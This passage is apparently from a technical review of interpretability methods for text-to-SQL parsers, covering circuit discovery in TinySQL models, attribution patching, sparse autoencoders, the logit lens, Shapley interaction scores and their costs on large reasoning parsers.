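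Experiments on tool use, where a model must decide whether to call an external program and which one, suggest which hidden states to test in a decoder-only parser. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) moved hidden states between prompts that differed in their request verb. The state at the verb had the most effect in the lower layers, but in higher layers the effect shifted to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first output token. Replacing the state at that position in layer 24 produced a tool call for every test prompt that had not originally led to one.

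Choosing a column may follow a similar path, from the words of the question and schema to the position just before the column name. But a strong effect at the last position does not show that the model makes the choice there. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the hidden state at the last position of a tool request with one from a greeting. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average change in the top token's score before the softmax grew from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33. According to the paper, the state at that position includes information accumulated in earlier layers. To locate the choice of `year`, a researcher would also have to change the individual attention heads and feed-forward modules that write to that position.

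## Attributing the output to components inside small text-to-SQL models

Blocking attention in T5 tested whole routes between the question, the schema and the query, whereas Harrasse and colleagues looked for the individual attention heads and feed-forward modules that a parser needs for one kind of query. Researchers call a set of such components a circuit if it can reproduce most of the behavior on its own. They represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input.

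### Five levels of SQL

Harrasse and colleagues considered Spider too complex and noisy for this work, so they generated a simpler dataset, TinySQL. Its queries come in five levels:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `SELECT` and `FROM` | `SELECT salary FROM employees` |
| 2 | Ordering | `SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC` |
| 3 | Functions such as `COUNT` and `MIN` | `SELECT MIN(code) AS MIN_code FROM orders ORDER BY code DESC` |
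| 4 | Conditions, in 80% of queries | `… WHERE salt LIKE '%z%' …` |
| 5 | A second table, in 73% of training queries | `… JOIN pairs ON workflow_templates.like_id = pairs.user_id …` |

The car query, with its `avg` and WHERE clause, would belong to level 4. A program generates the questions from templates, and each question is followed by the schema, a `CREATE TABLE` statement with 2 to 12 columns. In the basic version, the question uses the exact names from the schema. The synonym version replaces 80% of table names and 50% of column names with synonyms, so a question may ask for the "date of birth" and "url" from "refinement options" when the schema has `birthday`, `website` and `search_filters`.

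The researchers trained three decoder-only models on this data. The smallest has 33 million parameters, two layers and 16 heads per layer, and had previously learned to write simple stories. The other two are Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. On the synonym version of level 3, the smallest model wrote 85.6% of queries exactly right, and the larger two about 99%.

### A shortcut in the smallest model

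The first experiment did not require access to the model's internals. Harrasse and colleagues changed a table or column name in either the question or the schema and checked whether the 33-million-parameter model's output got worse. If it didn't, the model was probably not using that source. At level 1, the model took table names from the schema and column names from the question.

This shortcut is efficient because the schema contains only one table, whose name always follows `CREATE TABLE`, and the question lists exactly the columns to select. The model can therefore write a correct query without matching any word in the question to a schema item.

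The synonym version was meant to prevent this, and it does force the model to look up the renamed columns in the schema. But the first four levels still have only one table per schema, so the model can keep copying the table's name without understanding "refinement options". High accuracy on these levels is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose between tables.

### Edge attribution patching

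Activation patching, which copies vectors from one run into another, can also show how much an edge matters, but it needs a separate run for every edge. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has about 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once with gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced it with the formula

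Δₑ L = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

where e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that the edge carries in the clean and corrupted runs, and L is a measure of the output, such as the score of the correct token. The formula is close to gradient times input, but it scores a connection inside the model instead of a word, and the corrupted prompt serves as the baseline. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

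Suppose the question asks for "salary" and the corrupted version replaces that word with a random one. An edge carries (2.0, 1.0) in the clean run and (0.5, 1.0) in the corrupted run. If the gradient is (0.4, 0.9), the score is −1.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 = −0.6, so the method predicts that patching this edge would lower L by 0.6. L is more sensitive to the second number, but that number didn't change, so it adds nothing to the score.

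The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects matched the real ones only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. The method also fails completely if L is at a minimum in the clean run, because every gradient is then zero. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that a variant is more accurate if it averages the gradients at points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients does.

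Despite these errors, the method outperformed a slower automatic one on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that people had already worked out by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend using the faster method to discard most edges, then testing the rest with real patching.

### The heads that patching selects

Harrasse and colleagues corrupted one part of the prompt at a time, such as the table name in the question, the column name in the schema or the word that gives the sort direction. For each part, they scored the edges on 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs. They kept only the edges that ranked in the top ten in every batch, or in 80% of batches at level 3. The circuit consists of the attention heads at the ends of those edges.

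They then disabled every other head by setting its output to zero and measured how much accuracy was left. The feed-forward modules stayed in place. All the models had trained on synonyms:

| Parameters | Trained on | Tested on | Components kept | Accuracy recovered | Random circuits of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| 33 million | Level 3 | Level 1 | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
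| 33 million | Level 3 | Level 2 | 16 of 32 heads | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| 33 million | Level 3 | Level 3 | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| 1 billion | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 16 layers | 82% | – |

The selected heads always beat random ones, so the scores contain information about which heads matter. But the random baselines are high. In the second row, patching reaches a recovered accuracy of 97.6%, which is much less impressive given that 19 randomly chosen heads reach 82.8%.

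The method worked poorly on the larger models. Their top edges mostly involved feed-forward modules, so the method selected few attention heads, and those recovered only 5% to 10% of accuracy. The researchers then kept a whole layer whenever any of its heads scored highly, which produced the last two rows of the table. A circuit with 14 of 16 layers explains very little because it rules out only two.

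### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

Zero-ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean-ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. If one number in the output is 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 on three prompts, mean-ablation sets it to 5.0 each time, which removes only the differences between prompts. Zero-ablation also removes the constant 5.0, which later components may depend on to work normally, whatever the question.

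Mean-ablation and zero-ablation give very different circuits. For the smallest model at level 1, the mean-ablation circuit had four heads and recovered 93.7%, while the zero-ablation circuit had 14 heads and recovered 85.4%. For the model trained on level 3 and tested on level 2, a single head recovered 99.0% under mean-ablation.

That last figure is hard to believe as a description of how the parser works. Only attention can move names from the prompt to the query, so one head in the first layer would have to carry all of them. The averages may still have contained information about the test prompts. Harrasse and colleagues also found that random circuits of the same size did about as well, so they left the mean-ablation circuits out of their main results. Their conference poster nevertheless reports that minimal circuits use 12% to 30% of a model's components, which closely matches the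 mean-ablation results.

Zero-ablation has the opposite weakness of inflating the size of circuits, as Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge. Like the zeroed vectors in the T5 experiments, it creates states that never occurred in training, so some heads may be in the circuit only because the model breaks down without their usual constant output.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state usually has no clear meaning, because models can store many kinds of information in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts a vector x into a longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard equations:

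f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ close to x while keeping few features active.

For example, an autoencoder for two-number vectors might have three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It could rebuild the vector (1.4, 1.4) as 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, or as 2 times the third alone. The limit on active features favors the second option. If the third direction was active mainly when the model was about to write a table name, a researcher could label it a table-name feature.

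Harrasse and colleagues trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward modules. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its input vector had numbers, with only 16 active at a time. The rebuilt vectors lost less than 5% of the variance. To get a circuit, they found the smallest set of top-ranked features that kept the model's output nearly the same. They then used the size of the decoder weights to trace those features back to heads and neurons.

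In the smallest model, these circuits recovered 80.6% of accuracy at level 1, 87.7% at level 3, 82.2% at level 4 and 70.0% at level 5. They contained 9 to 11 heads, all in the first layer, and usually every feed-forward neuron in that layer. The Qwen model's circuit recovered 88.1%, better than the 71.6% from patching, but it kept all the heads in 8 of the 24 layers and at least half of the heads in every other layer. Overall, it kept about 70% of the model's components. Without random baselines for these circuits, it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from choosing the right components and how much from keeping so many.

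Harrasse and colleagues used the features only to locate components. A more direct test would be to turn a feature up or down and see whether the parser wrote a different column. Researchers disagree about how well such steering works in general. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found it much more effective than a 2025 study had reported, provided the features were labelled with the 2026 paper's own method.

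### Agreement between the methods

If patching and autoencoders independently selected the same heads, that would be good evidence that those heads matter. Harrasse and colleagues compared how much patching circuits overlapped with autoencoder circuits and with random ones, and concluded that the overlap with autoencoder circuits was consistently higher. But their figures for the first layer of the smallest model show that it was not higher in one of four cases.

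The published lists of heads also make it possible to calculate the overlap expected by chance. If patching selects 8 of 16 heads and the autoencoder selects 9, they should share 8 × 9 / 16 = 4.5 heads on average even if the choices are unrelated:

| Trained on, tested on | Heads from patching | Heads from autoencoder | Shared | Expected by chance | Published overlap | Published overlap with random circuits |
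|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, level 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 87.5% | 52.6% |
| Level 3, level 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 70% | 74.9% |
| Level 3, level 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5.6 | 70% | 54.8% |
| Level 3, level 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 | 50% | 36.2% |

The methods clearly agree only in the first row, where random choices would share seven or more heads about 2% of the time. In the second row, patching kept 12 of the 16 heads, so a random selection would overlap with it by about 75%, and the autoencoder's selection overlapped slightly less. In the fourth row, the published random overlap of 36.2% looks too low, since ten heads chosen at random should include about 62% of the ten from patching. Unless the random circuits were smaller, the autoencoder did worse than chance there too. Across all four rows, the methods share 26 heads, compared with about 24 expected by chance.

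The disagreement is even larger in the second layer, where patching selected six to eight heads and the published autoencoder circuits contain none. The mean-ablation results also conflict with the autoencoder circuits, because head 11, the one head that recovered 99.0% at level 2, does not appear in the circuit for the same model and level.

A model can contain several real circuits for the same task. In T5, either of two routes could partly replace the other, and if the heads of these models are similarly redundant, several subsets may each be enough to write most queries. According to the conference poster, circuits are not unique, and the methods agree only about 60% of the time. A circuit therefore shows that its components can do the job, but not that the whole parser relies on them.

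Results also varied from prompt to prompt. When Harrasse and colleagues patched the model on four prompts that each asked for the first column of a three-column table, the important components still differed noticeably. A circuit averaged over hundreds of prompts may therefore not describe any one query well. By contrast, *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which similar circuits recur across models, though these mostly concern simpler behaviors, such as repeating a pattern from earlier in the text.

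The autoencoder results were more consistent with one another. In all three versions of the smallest model that the researchers compared, heads 1, 8 and 10 of the first layer were among the four most important heads for both table names and the columns used in sorting. These heads may have several functions, or they may copy any name from the prompt into the query.

### The logit lens

At the top of a language model, a matrix W_U converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the hidden state h at layer ℓ:

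logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W_U. The result is the token that the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. It requires no training, corrupted prompts or gradients.

Harrasse and colleagues applied the lens to the Qwen model on three questions. The table gives the layer, out of 24, at which the correct token first reached the top of the ranking:

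| Token | Query with `COUNT` | Query with `MIN` | Query with `ORDER BY` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `FROM` | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| `COUNT` or `MIN` | 17 | 21 | – |
| `AS` | 24 | 24 | – |
| Table name | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Column name | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first query, the table name `orders` ranked 25,178th at layer 19, 166th at layer 23 and first at layer 24. Average scores in the Qwen and Llama models show the same trend, with SQL keywords rising in earlier layers than table names.

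Harrasse and colleagues describe this as two phases, in which the model first identifies the intent of the query and then connects it to the schema. "First" here means in earlier layers. The lens was applied to each token just before the model wrote it, so the model had already written `COUNT` when it reached `orders`. The result therefore shows that names take more layers to settle than most keywords, but not that the model plans the structure of the whole query before choosing any names.

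`AS` doesn't fit the pattern. It is a keyword that always follows a function in these queries, so it should be one of the easiest tokens to predict from structure alone, yet it reached the top as late as the names did. Also, according to the paper's abstract, the middle layers match schema items, but the names in these examples reached the top only in the last layer.

The name may also appear late because of a limitation of the lens. W_U is trained on final hidden states, so a middle layer could represent `orders` in a form that W_U can't decode. A trained probe on the same layers could test this. However, the T5 experiments, which used a different method on a different kind of model, provide some independent support for the view that the choice of names finishes late, because blocking access to the schema did by far the most damage in the decoder's highest layers.

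### Limits of small models and synthetic questions

TinySQL leaves out much of what makes schema linking difficult. The car database has six tables, while a TinySQL schema has one at the first four levels. The questions are also unnatural, such as "Search for least duration in links beginning with the most duration". On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the synonym questions average between 26 and 46, compared with 89 for Spider's. Part of a circuit for these questions may therefore be decoding the templates.

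Harrasse and colleagues did not apply edge attribution patching to levels 4 and 5 because it took too much computation and gave diminishing returns. They therefore have no patching circuit for joins or for queries with a WHERE clause, including the car query. The only circuits for those levels come from autoencoders in the two-layer model, which has too few layers to show much about how deeper parsers distribute computation across their layers.

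It is also unclear what most of the selected components do. Someone still has to work out whether a head copies names, detects sorting words or does something else. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using language-model agents that form a hypothesis about a component and test it by intervening. They evaluated the agents on 84 partly artificial circuits with known answers and tried them on an arithmetic circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The agents produced useful explanations, though none of the four underlying models was best throughout. Nobody seems to have tried this on a text-to-SQL circuit.

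As of late 2026, no other group seems to have published a study that uses TinySQL either. The dataset, trained models and autoencoders are public, so other researchers could check whether the same heads emerge with a different random seed or with the more accurate version of attribution patching.

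## Long schemas, interacting inputs and parsers that reason first

The TinySQL models write each query in a single pass, usually from a schema with one table. The strongest parsers of late 2026 are hundreds of times larger. They write out their reasoning, run trial queries on the database and often choose among several attempts. A method that works on small models may need too much compute to run on these parsers, or may measure something different.

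### What a strong parser does

Many systems surround a general language model with fixed stages. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. One stage narrows the schema to the columns that look useful, another generates several queries, and a third repairs the ones that fail to run. A vote among the remaining queries decides the answer.

Another approach trains one model to do all of this. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, mainly by rewarding queries that returned the right result. Their parser, ReViSQL, reasons in writing and can query the database over several turns before it answers. It can also make 16 attempts, group them by result and return a query from the largest group.

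The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD. The highest score for a parser comes from a survey, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, and the other recent ones from The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The scores for T5 and for people come from the leaderboard on BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*:

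| Parser | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| T5-base | 12.89% |
| T5-large | 20.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72.8% |
| Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | 81.67% |
| People | 92.96% |

Rai and colleagues explained a parser the size of T5-base, and Shao and Nakashole explained one the size of T5-large. T5 models of these sizes answer between one in eight and one in five BIRD questions correctly. Zhu, Choi and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as T5-large.

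Mistakes in BIRD make its scores hard to interpret. Zhu, Choi and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 52% of BIRD's development examples. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s in August 2026 on 498 of those questions with corrected queries. ReViSQL scored 93.0% with 16 attempts, which matches the human score, although the people answered questions from the original test set.

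Spider 2.0 uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. The top score on its Snowflake version is 90.31%, according to the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. On the same leaderboard, the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.55% with a basic agent and 63.80% with a more elaborate one. An explanation of the language model alone would leave out whatever made that difference.

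### The cost of removing inputs one by one

The cost of a removal method is roughly the number of altered inputs times the number of output tokens per run. Suppose a question has ten words and its SQL query has 20 tokens. If the schema stays fixed, there are ten inputs to score. Scoring each of 1,000 columns as well raises that to 1,010. The last column of the table assumes a parser that writes 2,000 tokens per run, most of them reasoning:

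| Inputs scored | Method | Runs | Output tokens, SQL only | Output tokens, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | Leave-one-out | 11 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 10 words | Every subset | 1,024 | 20,480 | 2.0 million |
| 10 words, 1,000 columns | Leave-one-out | 1,011 | 20,220 | 2.0 million |
| 10 words, 1,000 columns | Kernel SHAP | 4,068 | 81,360 | 8.1 million |
| 10 words, 1,000 columns | Every subset | about 10³⁰⁴ | – | – |

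The figure for Kernel SHAP assumes 2n + 2,048 runs for n inputs, which is the limit in a common software library and the one Boyle and colleagues use. That is only about four runs per score, so the scores would be noisy.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the cost of ReViSQL's 16 attempts at $0.56, or 3.5 cents each. At that price, explaining one query with 4,068 runs would cost about $142. The actual cost would be higher, because each run also has to read the schema. If a column takes five tokens and half the columns remain in an average run, the parser would read about 10 million tokens of schema in total. AttnLink, by contrast, ranks all the columns in a single pass.

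A researcher with an open-weight model can avoid most of the computation for the output by holding the query fixed. This causes problems when the parser reasons before writing the query.

### Scoring phrases, columns and tables

Scoring larger units takes fewer runs. Captum, the library that Miglani and colleagues describe, lets a researcher treat several tokens as one unit. In a schema, the natural units are a whole column name and a table with all its columns.

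If the 1,000 columns belong to 50 tables of equal size, leave-one-out needs 61 runs to score the ten words and 50 tables. Scoring the 60 columns in the top three tables takes 60 more, for a total of 121 runs instead of 1,011. Boyle and colleagues warn that this kind of coarse-to-fine search can miss important parts of groups that did not score highest. In a database, that could happen when two tables contain the same information, because deleting either one would change little.

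Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets the user choose the groups. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who disliked raw meat. Scoring whole sentences highlighted the two relevant ones. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the explanation's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity here measures how quickly removing the top-scoring groups changes the prediction and how quickly restoring them brings it back.

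The 64% preference for groups made by people, reported earlier, comes from only about 40 comparisons. The preference ranged from 50% for a prompt-writing task to 75% for questions that required combining several facts. People without machine learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those with experience.

FeatureSHAP, described in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping for programming tasks. It uses a language model to split a prompt into meaningful pieces without changing the text. It then removes combinations of pieces, has the model being explained write new code each time, and estimates Shapley values from the similarity between the new code and the original code. A prompt of 200 tokens might become eight pieces, which have only 256 subsets.

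To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to prompts, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves. They kept only the prompts for which the model's output did not change, so the added sentence should have scored close to zero. FeatureSHAP scored these sentences lower than both random scoring and TokenSHAP, a similar method for single tokens. In a harder test that used sentences from other prompts, it also beat a language model that assigned scores directly. The tests used versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with up to 32 billion parameters and the closed model GPT-4.1-nano.

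This test is easier for a removal method than it looks, because the selection guarantees that deleting the sentence from the full prompt changes nothing, and that comparison is one of those used to calculate the sentence's score. The test also doesn't show whether the relevant pieces got the right scores. In a separate survey, 37 people with software or machine learning backgrounds generally found the explanations meaningful and useful, but that is only evidence that the explanations are plausible. Neither CafGa nor FeatureSHAP was built for SQL.

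### When a word and a column matter only together

Grouping can also hide how the inputs work together. In the earlier horsepower example, the question word "horsepower" and the column `horsepower` had Shapley values of 0.508 and 0.428. Grouped, they would score 0.94. We can't tell from any of these numbers whether the parser needed both.

An interaction score measures this directly. For inputs i and j, with a set T of other inputs present, the interaction is

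Δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T ∪ {i, j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T)

It is zero if the two inputs contribute independently. For Q and C with nothing else present, it is 0.95 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.47. With the word "average" also present, it is 0.97 − 0.30 − 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.45. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give a general formula that takes a weighted sum of such terms over all sets T. For pairs, the Shapley version is

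Iᵢⱼ = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T)

With three inputs, both sets have a weight of 1/2, so the interaction of Q and C is 0.46. If Q and C acted independently, the parser could have the same Shapley values, but the interaction would be 0.

A negative interaction means that the inputs can replace each other. If a question mentions horsepower twice, and either mention alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, as do both together, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Leave-one-out misses this redundancy because removing either mention leaves the probability at 0.9.

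The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. If f is the log-probability instead of the probability, the interaction of Q and C with nothing else present is −1.15. Q alone multiplies the probability by 15 and C alone by 10, so independent effects would multiply it by 150, from 0.02 to an impossible 3. The actual rise to 0.95 is smaller than that, which makes the interaction negative. Tools for explaining generated text often use logarithms, and a researcher who reads a negative interaction on that scale as redundancy could mistake inputs that reinforce each other for inputs that duplicate each other.

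The 1,010 inputs form 509,545 pairs and about 171 million triples, too many to test separately. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the observation that only a few interactions are usually large. SPEX writes the output as a sum over groups of inputs:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^{|S ∩ T|} · F(T)

Here S is the set of inputs present, and F(T) is a coefficient for the group T. With only Q and C as inputs, the coefficient for the pair is a quarter of the interaction, 0.47 / 4, or about 0.12.

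SPEX chooses its subsets so that the coefficients combine into a few hundred sums. If most coefficients are close to zero, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the runs with certain inputs switched on or off, which flips the coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on its group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so SPEX can identify the group even if some measurements are wrong. With Kang and colleagues' settings, 1,010 inputs would take about 38,000 runs.

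They evaluated explanations by how well these predicted the model's output for random subsets of the input:

R² = 1 − Σ(f̂ − f)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f̂ is the predicted output and f̄ is the average output. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods with one score per input. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

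Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs needed in *ProxySPEX*. They found that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs, so if three inputs matter together, some pairs of them probably matter too. Decision trees that build on one another's errors are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX trains such trees to predict the model's output from the inputs present, then calculates the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth of the runs in two comparisons, and did about 15% to 25% better than a linear model.

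Butler and colleagues also note that Shapley values can have an R² below zero on such tasks, which is worse than always predicting the average. Part of the reason may be that Shapley values are designed to account for the difference between the full and the empty input, while R² here is measured on inputs with about half their parts missing.

Their experiments used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) runs. For 1,010 inputs, that is 20,000 to 81,000 runs, which would cost about $700 to $2,800 at 3.5 cents each. For the ten words and 50 tables, it is about 700 to 2,800 runs, or $25 to $100. Grouping therefore works well with interaction scores, as long as the inputs of interest are in different groups.

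Thies and colleagues improved on this with ProxySHAP, which calculates interactions from the trees much faster and can correct for what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method. The correction becomes less reliable with more inputs, and the researchers recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published interaction scores for a text-to-SQL parser.

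### Influence that passes through written reasoning

Suppose a parser's reasoning includes the sentence "The filter is year < 1980." Once that sentence is in place, deleting "before" from the question may have almost no effect on the SQL, although "before" led the parser to write the sentence. The probability of a query y depends on all the reasoning texts r that the parser might write:

P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

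Altering the question while keeping the original reasoning measures only the question's direct effect, through the second factor. Measuring the total effect requires generating new reasoning for every altered question.

The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parser's reasoning contains the right condition in 90% of runs with the full question and in 30% without "before". The parser writes the right SQL 98% of the time when the condition is there and 5% when it isn't. Removing "before" then lowers the overall probability of the right SQL from 89% to 33%, but it would make no difference if the reasoning were held fixed.

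New reasoning also adds sampling noise. Boyle and colleagues request ten responses for each altered input. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error of an estimate from ten responses is 0.16, so small effects would go undetected.

CAGE, the 2025 method from Walker and Ewetz, needs less computation because it traces influence backwards through the text the model wrote. Its gains on multi-step tasks suggest that ignoring intermediate text loses a lot of information. For 2,000 generated tokens and 1,010 inputs, CAGE would need about 4 million scores, though one set of runs or gradients can supply many of them. It explains how one reasoning text led to the query, but doesn't show whether the parser would have reached the same query by other reasoning.

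Zhu, Choi and colleagues examined 33 failures of an early version of the parser ReViSQL and found that eight were consistent with the model ignoring a note in the prompt. In one case, the note defined "sodium-free" as `sodium = 0`, but the model wrote `sodium < 5`. They then trained the model to restate each note as a condition in its reasoning and check the query against that condition, and penalized it when it didn't. Only one of 23 later failures was consistent with the model ignoring a note.

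This suggests that a note has more influence on the query if the model first writes it down, but the counts are small, and the instructions and the training both changed. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning, replacing `sodium = 0` with `sodium < 5`, and check whether the SQL changes to match.

The reasoning text is not a reliable explanation by itself. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* makes this point about explanations a model writes on request, which come from the same process they are supposed to explain.

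If the parser has access to the database, deleting `year` from the prompt may not be enough, because the parser can find it by looking up the database's list of columns. The column would then score close to zero even if the query depends on it. To remove the column completely, the researcher would also have to hide it in the database.

### Different queries with the same meaning

Most attribution methods score input words by their effect on the probability of one exact output string. Suppose the parser writes `FROM cars_data WHERE year < 1980` with a probability of 0.6 and `FROM cars_data AS T1 WHERE T1.year < 1980` with a probability of 0.3. If removing "all" from the question swaps those probabilities, "all" gets a score of 0.3 for the original string, even though the two queries mean the same thing and the word affected only whether the parser used a table alias.

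A researcher could instead run the queries and count how often the result matches that of the original query. ReViSQL already groups its attempts by result to choose an answer. But queries with different meanings can return the same result. Zhu, Choi and colleagues used a program that searches for small databases on which two queries give different results. It found that 32.8% of the queries rewarded in training for returning the right result differed in meaning from the correct query. One query averaged item prices instead of order totals, which gave the same result because each of the customer's orders contained only one item.

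Two acceptable queries can also return different results. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that "a list of customers" could mean their names, their ID numbers or both.

Vitale and colleagues measure how similar two pieces of code are, including their structure and how data moves through them, rather than requiring an exact match. With SQL, a wrong query could score too high on this measure. The query that swaps `year` and `horsepower` has the same structure as the correct one and nearly the same text, but answers a different question. Running each query on several databases with different contents would catch more of these errors and add little computation compared with running the language model.

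### What closed weights rule out

The choice of method also depends on what the model's provider makes available:

| Access | Methods available |
|---|---|
| Text only | Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and interaction scores, using new output for each altered input |
| Text and probabilities for any chosen output | The same methods, plus LERG and perplexity tests on a fixed query |
| Open weights | All of the above, plus gradients, attention, probes, interventions, circuits, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens |

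Removal methods can help explain the behaviour of closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley". SPEX showed that an interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

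*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* proposes a way to explain a closed model's outputs without calling the model again for each explanation. The method trains a separate network to distinguish the model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network learns which sentences of a prompt make the pair look real. Its scores reflect patterns across many responses, and the paper describes them as observational rather than causal. Because the method scores whole sentences, a typical one-sentence database question would get only one score.

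Attention analysis, probing and interventions need access to a model's weights, so nobody outside the companies can use them on GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, and no other method replaces them. But strong parsers can be open. Kimi-K2.6 has open weights, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues have published the code, data and training recipe for ReViSQL. With enough computing power, researchers could repeat the T5 experiments on a parser that answers BIRD questions about as well as people do.

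## Where the explanations disagree, and why

Two methods can give opposite explanations of the same query even when neither contains a mistake. Applying each method to a toy parser whose workings are fully known shows how this happens.

### A parser with two cues

Suppose the toy parser picks the column `year` if the question contains either of two cues, the word "produced" (A) or the number "1980" (B). Let a be 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b do the same for B. The probability of `year` is

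f(a, b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The car question contains both cues, so a and b are both 1 and the probability is 1.

Leave-one-out gives A a score of f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, because B alone is enough, and B gets 0 for the same reason. The plain gradient is also 0 for both cues, since the slope of f with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when b is 1, and the same holds with a and b swapped. *GrAInS* (2025) describes SmoothGrad, a variant that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The average is still 0 here, because the noise moves 1 − b above and below 0 equally.

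Shapley values average over the order in which the cues arrive. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the reverse happens. Each cue therefore gets ½. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same answer. Along the path, a and b both equal α, so the slope is 1 − α, and

∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½

LIME gives each cue anything from 0 to ½, depending on how quickly its weights decline with distance.

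The attention weights depend on how the parser works internally. Suppose one head attends to two cues, "produced" and "1980", which have the same value vector v. With a weight of w on "produced" and 1 − w on "1980", the head produces wv + (1 − w)v = v for any w. A heat map could show 90% of the attention on either word, and the query would be the same. If a hidden state stores the two cues separately, a probe can find both.

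| Method | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | ½ |
| Attention | w | 1 − w |
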